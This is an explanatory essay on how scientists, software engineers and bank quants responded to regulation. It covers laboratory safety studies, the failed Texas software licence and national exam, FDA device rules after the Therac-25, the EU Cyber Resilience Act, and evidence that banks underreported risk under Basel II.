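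A laboratory that kept failing received a third letter, which threatened to close it and to tell its federal funders. This letter always worked, even though the university had only ever closed laboratories over financial misconduct or scientific fraud, never over safety.

The researchers heard about the professors only from the staff who had to chase them, so the professors' reasons are second-hand. The researchers also stress that the persistent cases involved a small part of the faculty. Most academics in earlier studies complied with outside rules most of the time.

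### Seventeen months in one laboratory

Joelle Evans, who studies professional work, spent about two and a half days a week for 17 months in a large American laboratory that researched blood diseases and cancer. She followed scientists through their experiments as a newcomer would. In *Co-Opting Regulation*, Evans and Silbey (2021) used her notes and 33 interviews to identify 230 episodes involving hazardous materials and 33 safety practices that recurred in them.

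For each practice, the researchers asked which of four hazards the scientists recognised. Safety regulations mostly concern harm to people's bodies and to the environment, but the scientists also worried about contaminating their experiments and losing their colleagues' trust. They expected strict compliance with the 15 practices that involved all four hazards, whether the rule came from the law or the laboratory.

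The handling of radioactive materials is one example of strict compliance. The law required users to record in a logbook how much they used and threw away. A researcher called Praveet found a radioactive spill in a shared oven, but nobody had signed the log since his own last entry. He emailed the whole laboratory to demand that the person responsible come forward. Some people became so nervous that they wore their radiation badges for work that did not require them. The culprit eventually confessed, and Walter, the senior scientist, gave them a lecture and new training. Walter said the amount spilled could have caused a burn at most, and that the carelessness worried him more. The scientists had internalized the rule, since they enforced it on one another without an inspector.

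The rules required lab coats, which protected only the wearer, for most tasks, but experienced scientists wore them only for work they considered particularly dangerous. One scientist said she knew a colleague was handling radioactivity when he put on his coat, so wearing one all the time would have made it useless as a warning. A technician's mentor told her that coats slowed her movements and made spills more likely. Scientists also mocked people who wore them. They told newcomers that "laboratory coats are for when you are cold", and a new doctoral student called herself and two others the lab coat gang.

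The scientists made their own rules where the law had none. The laboratory worked with a virus that could infect humans, and its effects were unknown. Official training and inspections took place at most once or twice a year, so the scientists decided that anyone who wanted to use the virus cabinet must first speak to one of two experienced colleagues, who supervised and trained them. They also taught each other skills that no regulation described. The safety office told people to keep phenol, which gives off toxic vapour, tightly closed, but did not explain how to do this while moving it between dozens of tubes. Praveet taught a technician to open and close each tube with two fingers of one hand while holding the pipette in the other. But another technician forgot his mentor's method for dissecting mouse embryos and threw plates full of bloody liquid into a bin meant for sharp objects.

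Compliance was symbolic in only three of the 33 practices. Fire rules required 18 inches of clear space between the tops of shelves and the ceiling. Before each inspection, Walter went around with a stick marked at 18 inches and removed whatever was piled too high. The clutter gradually came back. Walter suggested that inspections every three or six months would keep the place tidier.

Evans and Silbey conclude that the scientists accepted the substance of the regulations and used them to strengthen their control over the work. The logbook, for instance, existed so that outsiders could hold the laboratory to account, but Praveet cited a missing entry when he demanded that a colleague own up. This suggests that experts are most likely to adopt a rule when it also guards against hazards they already recognise.

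However, the match between hazards and compliance is suspiciously exact. The strict group contained all 15 practices with four hazards and none of the other 18. Evans and Silbey inferred the hazards partly from what scientists said and did, and people may treat a breach as a betrayal of trust because they already take the rule seriously. In that case, the concern about trust would be a result of strict compliance as well as a cause.

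The study also did not test whether the scientists' judgement kept them safe. Their complaint about coats had some merit. One pointed out that some colleagues wore every required layer and then carried tubes of virus across the room to a shared centrifuge, where the virus could spill. But a scientist who puts on a coat only for dangerous work has to predict which work will go wrong. Walter made newcomers wear coats in the room where they grew cells, because he thought they knew too little to protect themselves in other ways.

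### What can go down the drain?

Safety staff have to deal with these habits from outside the laboratory. In *Governing the gap*, Huising and Silbey (2011) report on a six-year study of how safety staff did so at a university given the pseudonym Eastern. In 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected Eastern for five days and recorded more than 3,000 violations. The agency and the university regarded all but one as minor, and Eastern had no history of toxic spills or emissions. The EPA's main complaint was that laboratories followed no uniform practice and that nobody could say who was responsible for what. In 2001 the university settled the case by promising to build a safety management system within five years.

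Eastern hired a coordinator for each department, or one for several small departments, to inspect laboratories and persuade scientists to correct problems. The coordinators had some laboratory experience but little specialist training, and the university's established experts on radiation, chemicals and biological hazards mostly ignored them. The inspection checklists were also vague. One item was whether chemicals were "stored appropriately when not in use", with no definition of "appropriately" or "in use".

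Huising and Silbey identify four practices that the coordinators developed to keep laboratories close to the standard, and illustrate them with the question of what scientists could pour down a sink. The coordinators began by comparing their difficulties at weekly meetings, a practice Huising and Silbey call "narrating the gap". They found that they had received conflicting advice. One specialist had told them to sterilise animal waste with bleach but not to pour bleach down the drain.

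The coordinators asked anyone who might know the answer, a practice called "inquiring without constraint". A coordinator's spouse told them that a 10% bleach solution was enough to decontaminate blood. Scientists soaked blood for between one and 30 minutes, and after more research the coordinators settled on 20. Some scientists also poured chemicals into small drains because they believed equipment in the basement would purify the waste. The specialists said they knew little about the plumbing, so one coordinator asked a contact in the facilities department.

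The coordinators then combined these accounts. One old building had once had its own treatment plant, and several buildings from the 1960s had tanks that neutralised acid, though later renovations had removed or disconnected some of them. Scientists had kept their pouring habits when they moved and had taught them to younger colleagues, so a practice that was legal in one building had spread to others where it was illegal.

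Finally, the coordinators reached a "pragmatic accommodation" by having stickers put above laboratory sinks, listing 11 categories of substances that could go down the drain. Scientists had to bottle everything else for collection. The specialists objected that no single list could suit every laboratory and that this one would create more waste than necessary. The coordinators agreed that the list was imperfect but thought a simple rule would raise overall compliance.

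The study explains how staff can make a vague rule usable, but it does not count violations before and after the sticker. The coordinators also had favourable conditions, including outside pressure, unscheduled time to investigate, and managers who left them alone. Eastern had much more trouble with penalties. The settlement required it to describe the consequences of breaking the rules, and staff, lawyers and faculty spent hundreds of hours negotiating them. Two pages of guidelines grew into a 12-page document full of qualifications. Huising and Silbey conclude in their 2013 paper that the system ended up shielding professors from responsibility.

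### Different rules for biologists and chemists

The same settlement let Silbey (2019), in *Why do laws need to be practical?*, compare two departments at Eastern. She followed the biologists and chemists, who worked in adjoining buildings and together produced 70% of the university's hazardous waste. She expected both groups to resist, and thought that any differences would depend on the risks in each laboratory or how its head ran it. Instead, the differences were between the departments.

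The biologists saw the new system as a burden on their research. At one meeting a professor asked, "Why don't we just tell them that we don't want to do this?", and the others laughed. The chemists considered safety part of chemistry and thought they already did it better than the university's safety staff. One told a biologist, "We can't be scientists in one way and environmental citizens in another."

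Both departments bargained over who would enforce the rules. The biologists wanted someone from the central administration, because an employee of the department might not dare to tell a senior professor that a laboratory was dangerous. The chemists wanted one of their own, because they thought outsiders did not know enough chemistry to recognise a hazard. The university gave each department its own coordinator and a partner in the central safety office. Biology accepted central training and standard inspection forms. Chemistry kept its own training and records, and for about six months refused to use the standard form, although the planners had adapted it from the chemists' own form.

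Silbey attributes the difference to the history and daily work of each science. Chemists have known for centuries that their materials are dangerous, and people have long moved between chemistry laboratories and an industry with strict safety rules. One chemist did not want to be embarrassed when students went to work at DuPont. Molecular biology is much younger, and its rules on recombinant DNA date only from the 1970s. Biology laboratories also had permanent managers and technicians to whom professors could hand over safety work, while chemistry professors dealt more directly with their students.

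Eastern later passed an EPA audit, and inspections found about as many violations in biology as in chemistry. Silbey argues that both departments complied because the university had fitted the system to the way each worked. This is plausible, but no similar department had to follow an unadapted version for comparison. Money probably helped too. Resistance to the initial plan disappeared when the administration promised to pay for new staff, and biology and chemistry received four of the first five coordinators. The chemists also carried out one of their two yearly inspections without the central office, which makes the similar totals somewhat less convincing.

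The same small research group did all of these studies, at one or perhaps two elite universities. Silbey calls Eastern an outlier, chosen because it had the resources to develop a model for other universities. Studying it shows how scientists and safety staff can respond to rules. If a rich and committed university struggles to hold professors to account, money and goodwill are evidently not enough. But the studies cannot show how common these responses are, or what happens in a poorer university or in a company laboratory, where a manager can give a scientist orders. The inspection records also date from the system's early years, when habits may still have been changing.

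Silbey's team surveyed safety managers at several hundred American universities and received 177 replies. Safety procedures had reached further into laboratories at universities where the chemistry department was heavily involved in safety policy, whether or not biology was also involved. Whether the EPA had inspected the university made no difference. The survey supports Silbey's finding that disciplines matter, but it relied on safety managers' answers rather than observation of scientists at the bench.

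## Why did licensing of software engineers fail to take hold?

American universities answer to funders and environmental inspectors for what happens in their laboratories, but most people who write software answer only to an employer or a client, even when their code controls cars or power grids. From 1998, some engineers tried to bring them into the personal licensing system that already covered bridge designers. The effort produced a licence and a national exam, but hardly anyone applied for either. Rules for the software itself, whoever wrote it, reached far more of the industry.

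### The Texas licence

American states license professional engineers, usually after an accredited degree, four years of experience and two exams, the first on engineering fundamentals and the second on a specialty. Only licensed engineers may offer engineering services directly to the public or sign the designs for a road or building that a state agency has to approve. In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers became the first state board to recognise software engineering as a specialty.

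Licensing of software engineers failed to take hold partly because of the word "engineer". Texas law reserved the title for licence holders, but so many programmers called themselves software engineers that the state licensing board feared the restriction would hurt their businesses, according to *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (Speed, 1999), by the board's former executive director. Because no exam existed, the board required applicants to have at least 16 years of engineering work, or 12 if they had an accredited engineering degree, and references from nine people, five of them licensed engineers. The board licensed Don Bagert first and then more than 60 others, according to *Finally, a PE Path for Software Engineers* (Wittliff, 2012), a column by the president of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE).

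The law covered only some programmers. Work on embedded systems and machinery counted as engineering, but most financial and business software did not. Texas, like nearly every other state, also exempted employees who worked only on their own company's products. Speed called them the largest class of engineers in the country and advised them to practise "title abstinence", which meant never calling themselves engineers outside the company. The *Texas Engineering Practice Act* now lists software among the exempt products. A programmer employed by a company that makes heart monitors therefore needs no licence to write the monitors' code, but an outside consultant hired for the same engineering work does. The Act lets the board require a licensed engineer to design and seal particular exempt products if public safety calls for it.

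### Why the ACM left

Two American societies represented computing professionals, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, which is part of the electrical engineers' institute. They had worked together since 1993 to make software engineering a profession, and they sponsored a code of ethics and a guide to the field's "body of knowledge", the things every practitioner should know. Kaner, in *Software Engineering's "Body of Knowledge"*, argues that supporting licensing was a key reason for creating the guide. In 1998 the societies set up a permanent joint committee, and the Texas board asked for their help with an exam.

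In May 1999 the ACM's governing council voted to oppose licensing as premature and pulled out of the work on the Texas exam. In June 2000 the ACM also left the joint committee because it had concluded that the committee had become too closely tied to licensing.

*Not Now, Not Like This*, which explained the 1999 vote, questioned whether any test could show that those who passed would never write programs that endangered the public. The ACM's advisory panel had concluded that nobody knew how to devise such a test. Software had no equivalent of a building code, so an engineer who signed off a program would have no agreed standard to check it against. The council also feared that if it helped write the exam, the public would believe software engineers knew how to guarantee safety. A minority of the panel thought licensing was inevitable and the ACM should help shape it.

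Some council members also suspected the engineers' motives. Licensing bodies depend on fees, and programming was attracting more people than the older branches of engineering. In Canada, engineering bodies had sued Memorial University in Newfoundland for starting a software engineering programme outside its engineering college. The dispute was partly about jurisdiction, and both sides had an interest in the outcome.

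A task force under John Knight and Nancy Leveson then examined licensing for people who write safety-critical software, whose failure could kill or injure someone. Its members included specialists in aircraft software and medical devices. In *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, Knight and Leveson reported the task force's unanimous view that licensing was impractical and would not protect the public. The fundamentals exam tested thermodynamics and fluid mechanics, which few programmers study. Lawsuits over subjective marking had led the examiners to use only multiple-choice questions, which were unlikely to test judgement about safety. The body-of-knowledge project had explicitly left out the special knowledge needed for safety-critical work. Virtually everyone who designed or wrote such software would also be exempt as an employee.

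Another of the task force's arguments served programmers' interests more directly. American courts had refused to hear malpractice suits against software engineers because theirs was not a licensed profession. A licence would expose them to such suits and to insurance premiums that reached $50,000 a year in some professions. Knight and Leveson also worried that juries and insurers would end up deciding what counted as good engineering. That might well have happened, but people injured by bad software would have had a new way to seek compensation.

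Dennis Frailey argued for licensing in *Licensing Software Engineers* in December 1999. Many opponents said that licensing was not guaranteed to solve anything. Frailey replied that a degree guarantees nothing either, and that medical licensing does not stop all bad doctors but "certainly improves the odds". He added that licensing would force the field to work out what its members should know. He warned that if computing professionals refused to take part, other people would write the laws for them.

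The ACM was right that the Texas licence would reach few people. After four years, two Rice University professors reported in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* that it had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had asked them about it, and graduates working in Texas said it was practically invisible in the industry. The professors had been sceptical from the start and relied on their own contacts, but they had not seen the harm to university teaching that they had feared. The only change they noted at Rice was that their software engineering course had been renamed "software construction". Too few programmers had a licence to show whether it made their work safer.

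Canada went a little further. Ontario had licensed about 300 engineers specialising in software by 2002, but most had trained in other branches of engineering, and the rules did not make clear when a project needed a licensed software engineer.

### Eighty-one candidates

In 2006 the Texas board began requiring all applicants to take an exam. The only exams available were in other specialties, so the change effectively closed the route for software engineers. The following year NSPE, two IEEE bodies and the Texas board formed a consortium to get a national software exam. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the exams that state boards use, required letters of support from ten boards before it would start. The consortium had eight by early 2009 and all ten by August, when NCEES approved the exam.

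*A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure* (Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton, 2012) describes how the exam's designers decided what to test. A committee listed 186 professional activities and areas of knowledge, then asked software professionals to rate, from 0 to 4, how important each was for a newly licensed engineer to protect the public. The survey reached 4,386 working email addresses and drew 323 complete replies, about 7%. The 152 items with an average rating of at least 2.5 counted as validated. The finished exam plan had 80 questions, including 14 on working out what a program must do and 12 on safety, security and privacy.

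The ratings show what the practitioners who responded considered important. They cannot show that people who know these things write safer software, so the designers had not answered the ACM's main objection. The designers still expected ten states to begin requiring licences for people whose software could affect public safety, and the rest of the country to follow.

Candidates first sat the licensing exam in April 2013. By early 2018, 81 candidates had taken it over five sittings, and only 19 people had registered for the next one, according to NCEES. The organisation reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. In February 2018 its directors decided to end the exam after the April 2019 sitting.

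These numbers are surprising given the support that the exam's backers had reported. When NCEES announced the exam in 2009, it cited a survey in which two-thirds of software engineers favoured one. NSPE gives the figures as nearly 63% who agreed that software engineers should have a licence if their work affects public health, safety or welfare, and almost 62% who supported a national route to one. NSPE's *Alliance Builds Support for Software Engineering PE Exam* (2009) reports that the survey went to 3,500 members of the IEEE Computer Society, of whom 781 replied. About 16% of those who replied were already licensed engineers, but even if all of them were in favour, so were about 56% of the others. However, they had agreed that software engineers in general should be licensed for certain work, which is much easier to support than sitting an eight-hour exam oneself.

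Almost nobody had to take the exam. Companies that employed software engineers had resisted the consortium's effort, and Wittliff wrote that the consortium had never meant to "tamper with industry-exemption statutes". In the earlier inequality, *C* included months of study, while *F* was zero for an exempt employee. Tim Miller, who ran the exams at NCEES, said in NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) that it was "tough to get people to take the exam" if the state boards were not regulating the field.

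Employers could have created demand for licences by preferring licensed applicants, but Britain's experience suggests they had little reason to. British software engineers had been able to gain chartered status, a voluntary mark of professional standing, for about ten years. Trevor Burridge, a freelance consultant, reported alongside Speed's article that only a small minority had done so. Job advertisements asked for C++ and Java instead. Burridge suspected that employers did not mention chartered status because they thought few people had it, and that applicants did not pursue it because no advertisement mentioned it.

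Collins, writing for IEEE-USA, blames the fundamentals exam, which candidates had to pass first and for which many competent software engineers had the wrong background. The exam probably deterred some people, as the ACM's task force had predicted, but programmers would have had a reason to study thermodynamics for it if their jobs had depended on passing.

The exemption can be only part of the explanation, because engineers in other industries have it too. In April 2017, the chemical engineering exam had 317 first-time takers, the naval architecture and marine engineering exam had 55, and the software exam had 15. The difference is likely that some chemical engineers want to run consultancies or sign plans for a public authority, while few software projects needed anyone's signature.

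The licensing rule never reached most of the profession. An exemption in general engineering law did more to keep programmers outside the rule than the ACM's opposition, which did not stop the exam from going ahead.

### Medical devices after the Therac-25

American regulators had meanwhile found another way to deal with dangerous software, after accidents with a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and at least three died. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had built earlier models with hardware that prevented unsafe doses, but it left much of that job to software in the Therac-25. If an operator corrected the treatment type quickly enough, the machine could fire a beam at the strength meant for X-rays without the metal target that was normally in its path.

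Leveson, who later co-chaired the ACM's task force, investigated the accidents with Clark Turner. They found that the manufacturer's safety analysis had left out software errors and that the company had at first insisted that overdoses were impossible. They attributed the deaths to the company's practices rather than to one bad programmer. It had reused old code, documented it poorly and trusted it too much. Licensing the programmer would have corrected little of this.

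The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already controlled whether the Therac-25 could be sold. The agency had allowed it onto the market after the company gave notice that the machine was substantially equivalent to ones already in use, and had not examined the software closely. After the overdoses, the FDA declared the machine defective, told hospitals in 1987 to stop routine treatment with it, and insisted on repairs that included an independent hardware shutdown.

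The agency then began to look at software, and in 1991 it issued guidance on what its reviewers should ask of manufacturers whose devices contained computers. Rules that took effect in 1997 required manufacturers to control their design process and validate their software, which means checking that it does what users need. These requirements apply to the company that wants to sell the device, whether or not its programmers have licences or even degrees.

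Software faults still occurred. In 2002 guidance, the FDA reported that it had traced 242 of 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 to software. In 192 of those, the manufacturer had introduced the fault by changing the software after the first version. The figures do not measure how many faults the rules prevented, but they gave the agency a reason to insist that companies validate changes as well as new products. Aviation regulators also approve software as part of the aircraft, though the Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed that approval is unreliable when the checking behind it is inadequate.

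### The Cyber Resilience Act

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers almost every product that contains software and can connect to another device or network. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives baby monitors, smartwatches and apps as examples. Manufacturers must design products securely, fix vulnerabilities for years after the sale and attach the CE mark, which declares that a product meets European rules. They may not sell a product in the EU without the mark, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most manufacturers may assess their own products, but firewalls and a few other sensitive categories need an outside assessment.

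The draft alarmed open-source developers, who publish their code for anyone to use and change. It exempted open-source software only if it was supplied outside a "commercial activity", and that phrase might have covered a project that charged for support or accepted regular money from companies. In April 2023 a group of open-source organisations complained that legislators had not properly consulted them. The Python Software Foundation, the charity behind a widely used programming language, warned that it might become liable for every product containing Python code, although it earned nothing from those products, and that it might be unable to keep offering Python in Europe.

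Most of these critics accepted the aim of more secure products, but objected that the draft put duties on volunteers and charities that should have fallen on the companies selling products built on their code. Security researchers objected to the duty to tell authorities within 24 hours of any vulnerability that attackers were already using. They argued that the resulting collection of unrepaired vulnerabilities would tempt hackers and intelligence agencies.

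The final law, adopted in October 2024, met the first objection. It exempts people who contribute code to projects they do not run, as well as open-source software that its makers do not try to earn money from. It also created a category with lighter duties, the open-source software steward, for organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to code meant for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but the authorities cannot fine them. The company that puts the code into a product carries the main burden.

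The developers influenced the rule in their own favour, but this does not look like regulatory capture. Their objection was sound, since a charity that gives code away cannot control what thousands of companies build with it, and the duties moved to businesses better able to bear them. However, important code that nobody supports or sells now has no responsible party until a manufacturer uses it. Frailey's warning also proved fair, because outsiders had written a software law with little help from the people who make software, and open-source developers had to correct the draft late and in a hurry.

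The 24-hour deadline remained. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to file an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or a month after the second notification for an incident. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page explains that the national response team receiving a report may delay passing it to other countries for security reasons, which partly answers the researchers.

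The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting platform opened on the day the duty to report began, with some gaps. According to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), companies have to type each notification into an English-only web form. A company that picks the wrong national team may have to file again. Open-source software stewards must start reporting on 11 December 2027, when the Act's main requirements also take effect. They must report only to the extent that they are involved in developing a product, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

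After less than three months, nobody can say how many manufacturers are underreporting. The reporting deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an attack, and often only the company knows when that was. But outsiders can detect omissions more easily here than in laboratory work, because independent researchers find many attacks themselves and the US government publishes a running list of vulnerabilities that hackers have exploited. European authorities can compare that list with the reports they receive.

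### The American attestation

The US government tried to use its power as a customer to make software more secure. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a company whose software many federal agencies used. President Biden ordered new security standards in May 2021, and in September 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to use only software whose producers had attested in writing that they followed secure development practices. The government published a standard form in March 2024. A senior company official had to sign it, and a knowingly false statement could be a crime. Agencies were supposed to collect the forms for critical software by June 2024 and for other software by September.

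Suppliers did not normally have to attach evidence to the form, so an agency could not tell from it whether a company had changed its practices. In January 2025 President Biden ordered that suppliers submit proof for the government to check, but President Trump cancelled that order's attestation provisions in June. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the general requirement, which it considered burdensome and unproven. Each agency may now decide whether to ask for the form.

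The complaint that the form proved little was reasonable, but the obvious remedy was to demand evidence, and the administration had also dropped the plan to do that. The requirement was withdrawn less than four years after the first instruction, too soon to show whether it made federal software safer.

### Who can refuse the product?

An engineer's licence matters where somebody will reject unlicensed work, as a state agency does with unsigned plans for a road. Nobody in the American software industry had that role. By contrast, the FDA can keep a device off the market and European authorities can order a product withdrawn, so a manufacturer has to deal with them even if all its programmers disagree with the rules. The manufacturer is also responsible for the work of everyone involved, so regulating the product avoids a question that Knight and Leveson could not answer about whether a licensing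 law should cover testers, project managers or people who build spreadsheets.

Other differences between the two cases weaken the comparison. Patients had died before the FDA tightened its review of software, while no comparable disaster preceded the campaign for licensing in Texas. Medical devices are also a much narrower field than software in general, and device makers were used to regulation.

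Control of the market also does not ensure that anyone examines the product properly. The Therac-25 passed through the FDA before it hurt anyone. Most products under the Cyber Resilience Act will carry a CE mark that the manufacturer awarded itself, so the Act's effect will depend largely on how often the authorities inspect products. The American attestation was weaker still, since it was a promise to the federal government as a customer, and the next administration could stop asking for it. Some proposals to license AI developers would require permission before a company trains or releases a system, which is closer to FDA approval than to the licence that Texas offered Bagert.

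## How did quants respond to rules about their models?

Bank supervisors, like the FDA, can refuse a product. Since the late 1990s they have let large banks use mathematical models to calculate some of their own safety requirements, if a supervisor approves the models first. Quants, short for quantitative analysts, build these models. Many trained in physics or mathematics before joining a bank or hedge fund, where they price complicated contracts and estimate how much the firm could lose. They need no licence. Most of the evidence about how they responded to the rules is the figures their banks reported and the losses that followed, so it is better evidence about banks than about individual quants.

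### Why regulators let banks use their own models

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its owners instead of depositors and other lenders, and it absorbs losses first. Governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue large banks, so banks are tempted to hold less capital than is good for everyone else. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors, agreed on a common minimum, now known as Basel I. It gave each asset a risk weight between 0 and 100%, and a bank's capital had to equal at least 8% of the weighted total. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100% whether the borrower was a thriving multinational or a failing restaurant. A bank could therefore charge the restaurant more interest without needing more capital.

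Critics of Basel I were right that it encouraged risky lending, and large banks already employed quants who could tell safer borrowers from riskier ones. The Basel Committee first let banks use their own models for trading risks. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, extended the idea to loans. Regulators wanted riskier loans to require more capital and banks to manage risk better. The capital requirement thus became a rule that banks assessed themselves, much like the risk thresholds that AI developers now write for themselves.

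### One loan, two estimates

Under Basel II's internal ratings-based approach, a bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year (*PD*). In the simpler version, regulators supply the other numbers, including the loss given default (*LGD*), the share of the loan the bank would not recover, and the loan's maturity in years (*M*).

The formula starts from a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse. It estimates the share of similar borrowers who would default in that year (*D*), subtracts the share who default in an average year, and multiplies the result by the loss given default. The bank should already be covering average losses from the interest it charges. An adjustment (*m*) then raises the figure for longer loans, because a borrower has more time to get into trouble. The capital required per euro lent is:

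*K* = *LGD* × (*D* − *PD*) × *m*

*D* = N[(G(*PD*) + √*R* × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − *R*)]

Here N converts a point on the bell curve into a probability, and G does the reverse. *R* measures how closely companies' fortunes move together. Regulators set it at 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × *PD*), so they assume safer companies depend more on the general economy. The adjustment *m* is [1 + (*M* − 2.5) × *b*] ÷ (1 − 1.5 × *b*), where *b* = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln *PD*)². Dividing *K* by 8% gives the risk weight.

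Suppose a bank makes a company an unsecured €10 million loan with a loss given default of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years. The bank's quants could estimate the default probability at 1% or 0.5%.

| Step | *PD* of 1% | *PD* of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate in the very bad year, *D* | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Unexpected loss, *LGD* × (*D* − *PD*) | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Maturity adjustment, *m* | 1.26 | 1.33 |
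| Capital per euro lent, *K* | 7.4% | 5.6% |
| Risk weight | 92% | 70% |
| Capital for the loan | €739,000 | €557,000 |

The lower estimate saves the bank about €182,000 of capital, although the borrower is no safer. Basel II also multiplied the results by 1.06, which does not change the comparison. The curve is steepest for safe borrowers, so taking half a percentage point off an estimate of 10% lowers the risk weight only from 193% to 189%.

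### Two banks, one borrower

It is hard to test whether banks shaded their estimates, because nobody can observe a company's true probability of default. Germany's gradual move to Basel II provided an unusually good comparison. Of 1,603 German banks, 45 adopted the internal ratings approach, and supervisors approved their models one loan portfolio at a time over several years. While a portfolio awaited approval, the bank still had to report its borrowers' default probabilities, but these did not affect its capital requirements.

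Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the German central bank's register of large loans to find companies that had borrowed from two such banks at once. One bank had already moved its loan to the new approach and the other had not. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within a year, so their estimates should have been about the same, but the ones that counted towards capital were 22 to 29% lower.

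They were also too low in absolute terms. In the 2016 version of *The limits of model-based regulation*, the same researchers found that the estimates used for capital underpredicted actual defaults by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, a large error given that only 2 to 3% of these borrowers defaulted each year. The recession that followed the financial crisis cannot explain this, because the same banks' estimates for portfolios still waiting for approval were about right in 2008 and slightly too high in the next four years.

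The size of an honest mistake should not depend on how much the bank gains from it, so the researchers tested whether the gap was larger when the bank gained more. They sorted 237,985 loans under the new approach by the default probability the bank had reported.

| Reported default probability | Actual default rate as a multiple of the reported one | Capital per €100 lent, from reported figures | Capital per €100 lent, from actual defaults |
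|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The gap was widest for the safest-looking borrowers, where slightly lowering the estimate saves the most capital. But honest errors would produce some of this pattern, because sorting loans by the reported figure puts the most over-optimistic estimates in the lowest-risk group. A better test ranked companies by the average of the first estimates from all their banks. In that test, underreporting was about 7% greater for a fairly safe company than for a fairly risky one, a much smaller difference in the same direction.

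The comparison between banks is more persuasive. When several banks lent to the same company in the same year, those with less spare capital reported lower default probabilities, as did those that earned more of their income from lending. Random modelling errors should not vary with a bank's capital ratio. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they reported as lower, about 8.8% against 7.9% on average, which suggests that somebody in the bank knew about the risk. The researchers had to infer interest rates from repayments, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

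They also considered innocent explanations. The bank with the most optimistic view of a company is the most likely to offer it a loan, so risk estimates for new loans would tend to be too low even if nobody deliberately lowered them. Larger banks, which could afford more consultants, underreported less than smaller ones. The interest rates are evidence against optimism being the only explanation, but it may well account for part of the gap.

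The quants themselves may not have done anything wrong. Their models for the new approach were slightly better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default. Banks could not change an approved model without permission, and estimates for existing customers did not fall when their loans moved to the new approach. But there was a problem with new lending. By 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about a percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Some inputs depended on judgement, such as the quality of a company's managers, so a loan officer could lower the estimate by leaving out bad news. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people are rewarded for moving it.

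Supervisors had trouble seeing any of this because they checked hundreds of models one at a time and did not receive the interest rates. Defaults gave them little evidence either, since even a large portfolio of safe loans contains few. If a bank reports a default probability of 0.1% for each of 1,000 unconnected companies, it should expect one default a year, but three or more would occur by chance in about 8% of years. A supervisor who saw three defaults could not prove that the estimate was wrong. The *p* in the earlier inequality was therefore very small.

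Using actual default rates, the researchers calculated that these banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of the loans, 76% more than the rules required. Banks that adopted the approach also increased lending by about 9% compared with those that did not. The reform was meant to encourage safer lending, and some of the extra loans may have been useful, but the banks had less capital to absorb losses than regulators had intended.

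### Counting the bad days

A bank's trading desks can be checked faster, because they make or lose money every day. Trading rules for many years relied on value at risk, an estimate of the most a portfolio is likely to lose over a given period. If a bank says its one-day value at risk is $50 million at the 99% level, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. Anyone with the bank's daily results can count these days, which regulators call exceptions.

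The Basel rules penalize banks for too many exceptions, which are days when trading losses exceed the bank's value at risk. Capital for trading starts at three times the bank's ten-day value at risk. A bank with up to four exceptions in the past year is in the green zone and keeps that multiplier. With five to nine, it is in the yellow zone, where supervisors look more closely and the multiplier rises. At ten, the multiplier reaches its maximum of four. A bank can therefore hold less capital now by underreporting its risk, hoping that markets stay calm or that raising money will be cheaper by the time the penalty arrives.

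Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, examined this choice at some of the largest banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. Over 497 bank-quarters (one bank observed for one quarter), the banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the 0.63 that accurate models should produce. But the average was only 0.09 before the financial crisis, when banks were if anything too cautious, and rose to 1.52 from 2007 to 2009.

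Sudden market turmoil would explain some of that rise, so the researchers compared banks with each other in the same quarter and with themselves in other quarters. After a typical fall in capital (one standard deviation), a bank had 1.17 more exceptions the next quarter, more than twice the usual number. A poorly capitalised bank may hold riskier assets, but that alone should not produce more exceptions, because an honestly reported value at risk rises with the risk.

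Banks might lose capital and have bad models for the same reason, so the researchers also compared banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones. Banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as those just inside the green zone. A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to be careful, while one with five already faces much of the burden of extra supervision. The quality of the quants' work probably doesn't drop so sharply between the fourth exception and the fifth. However, the study covered a few dozen giant banks at most, so it is weak evidence about smaller ones.

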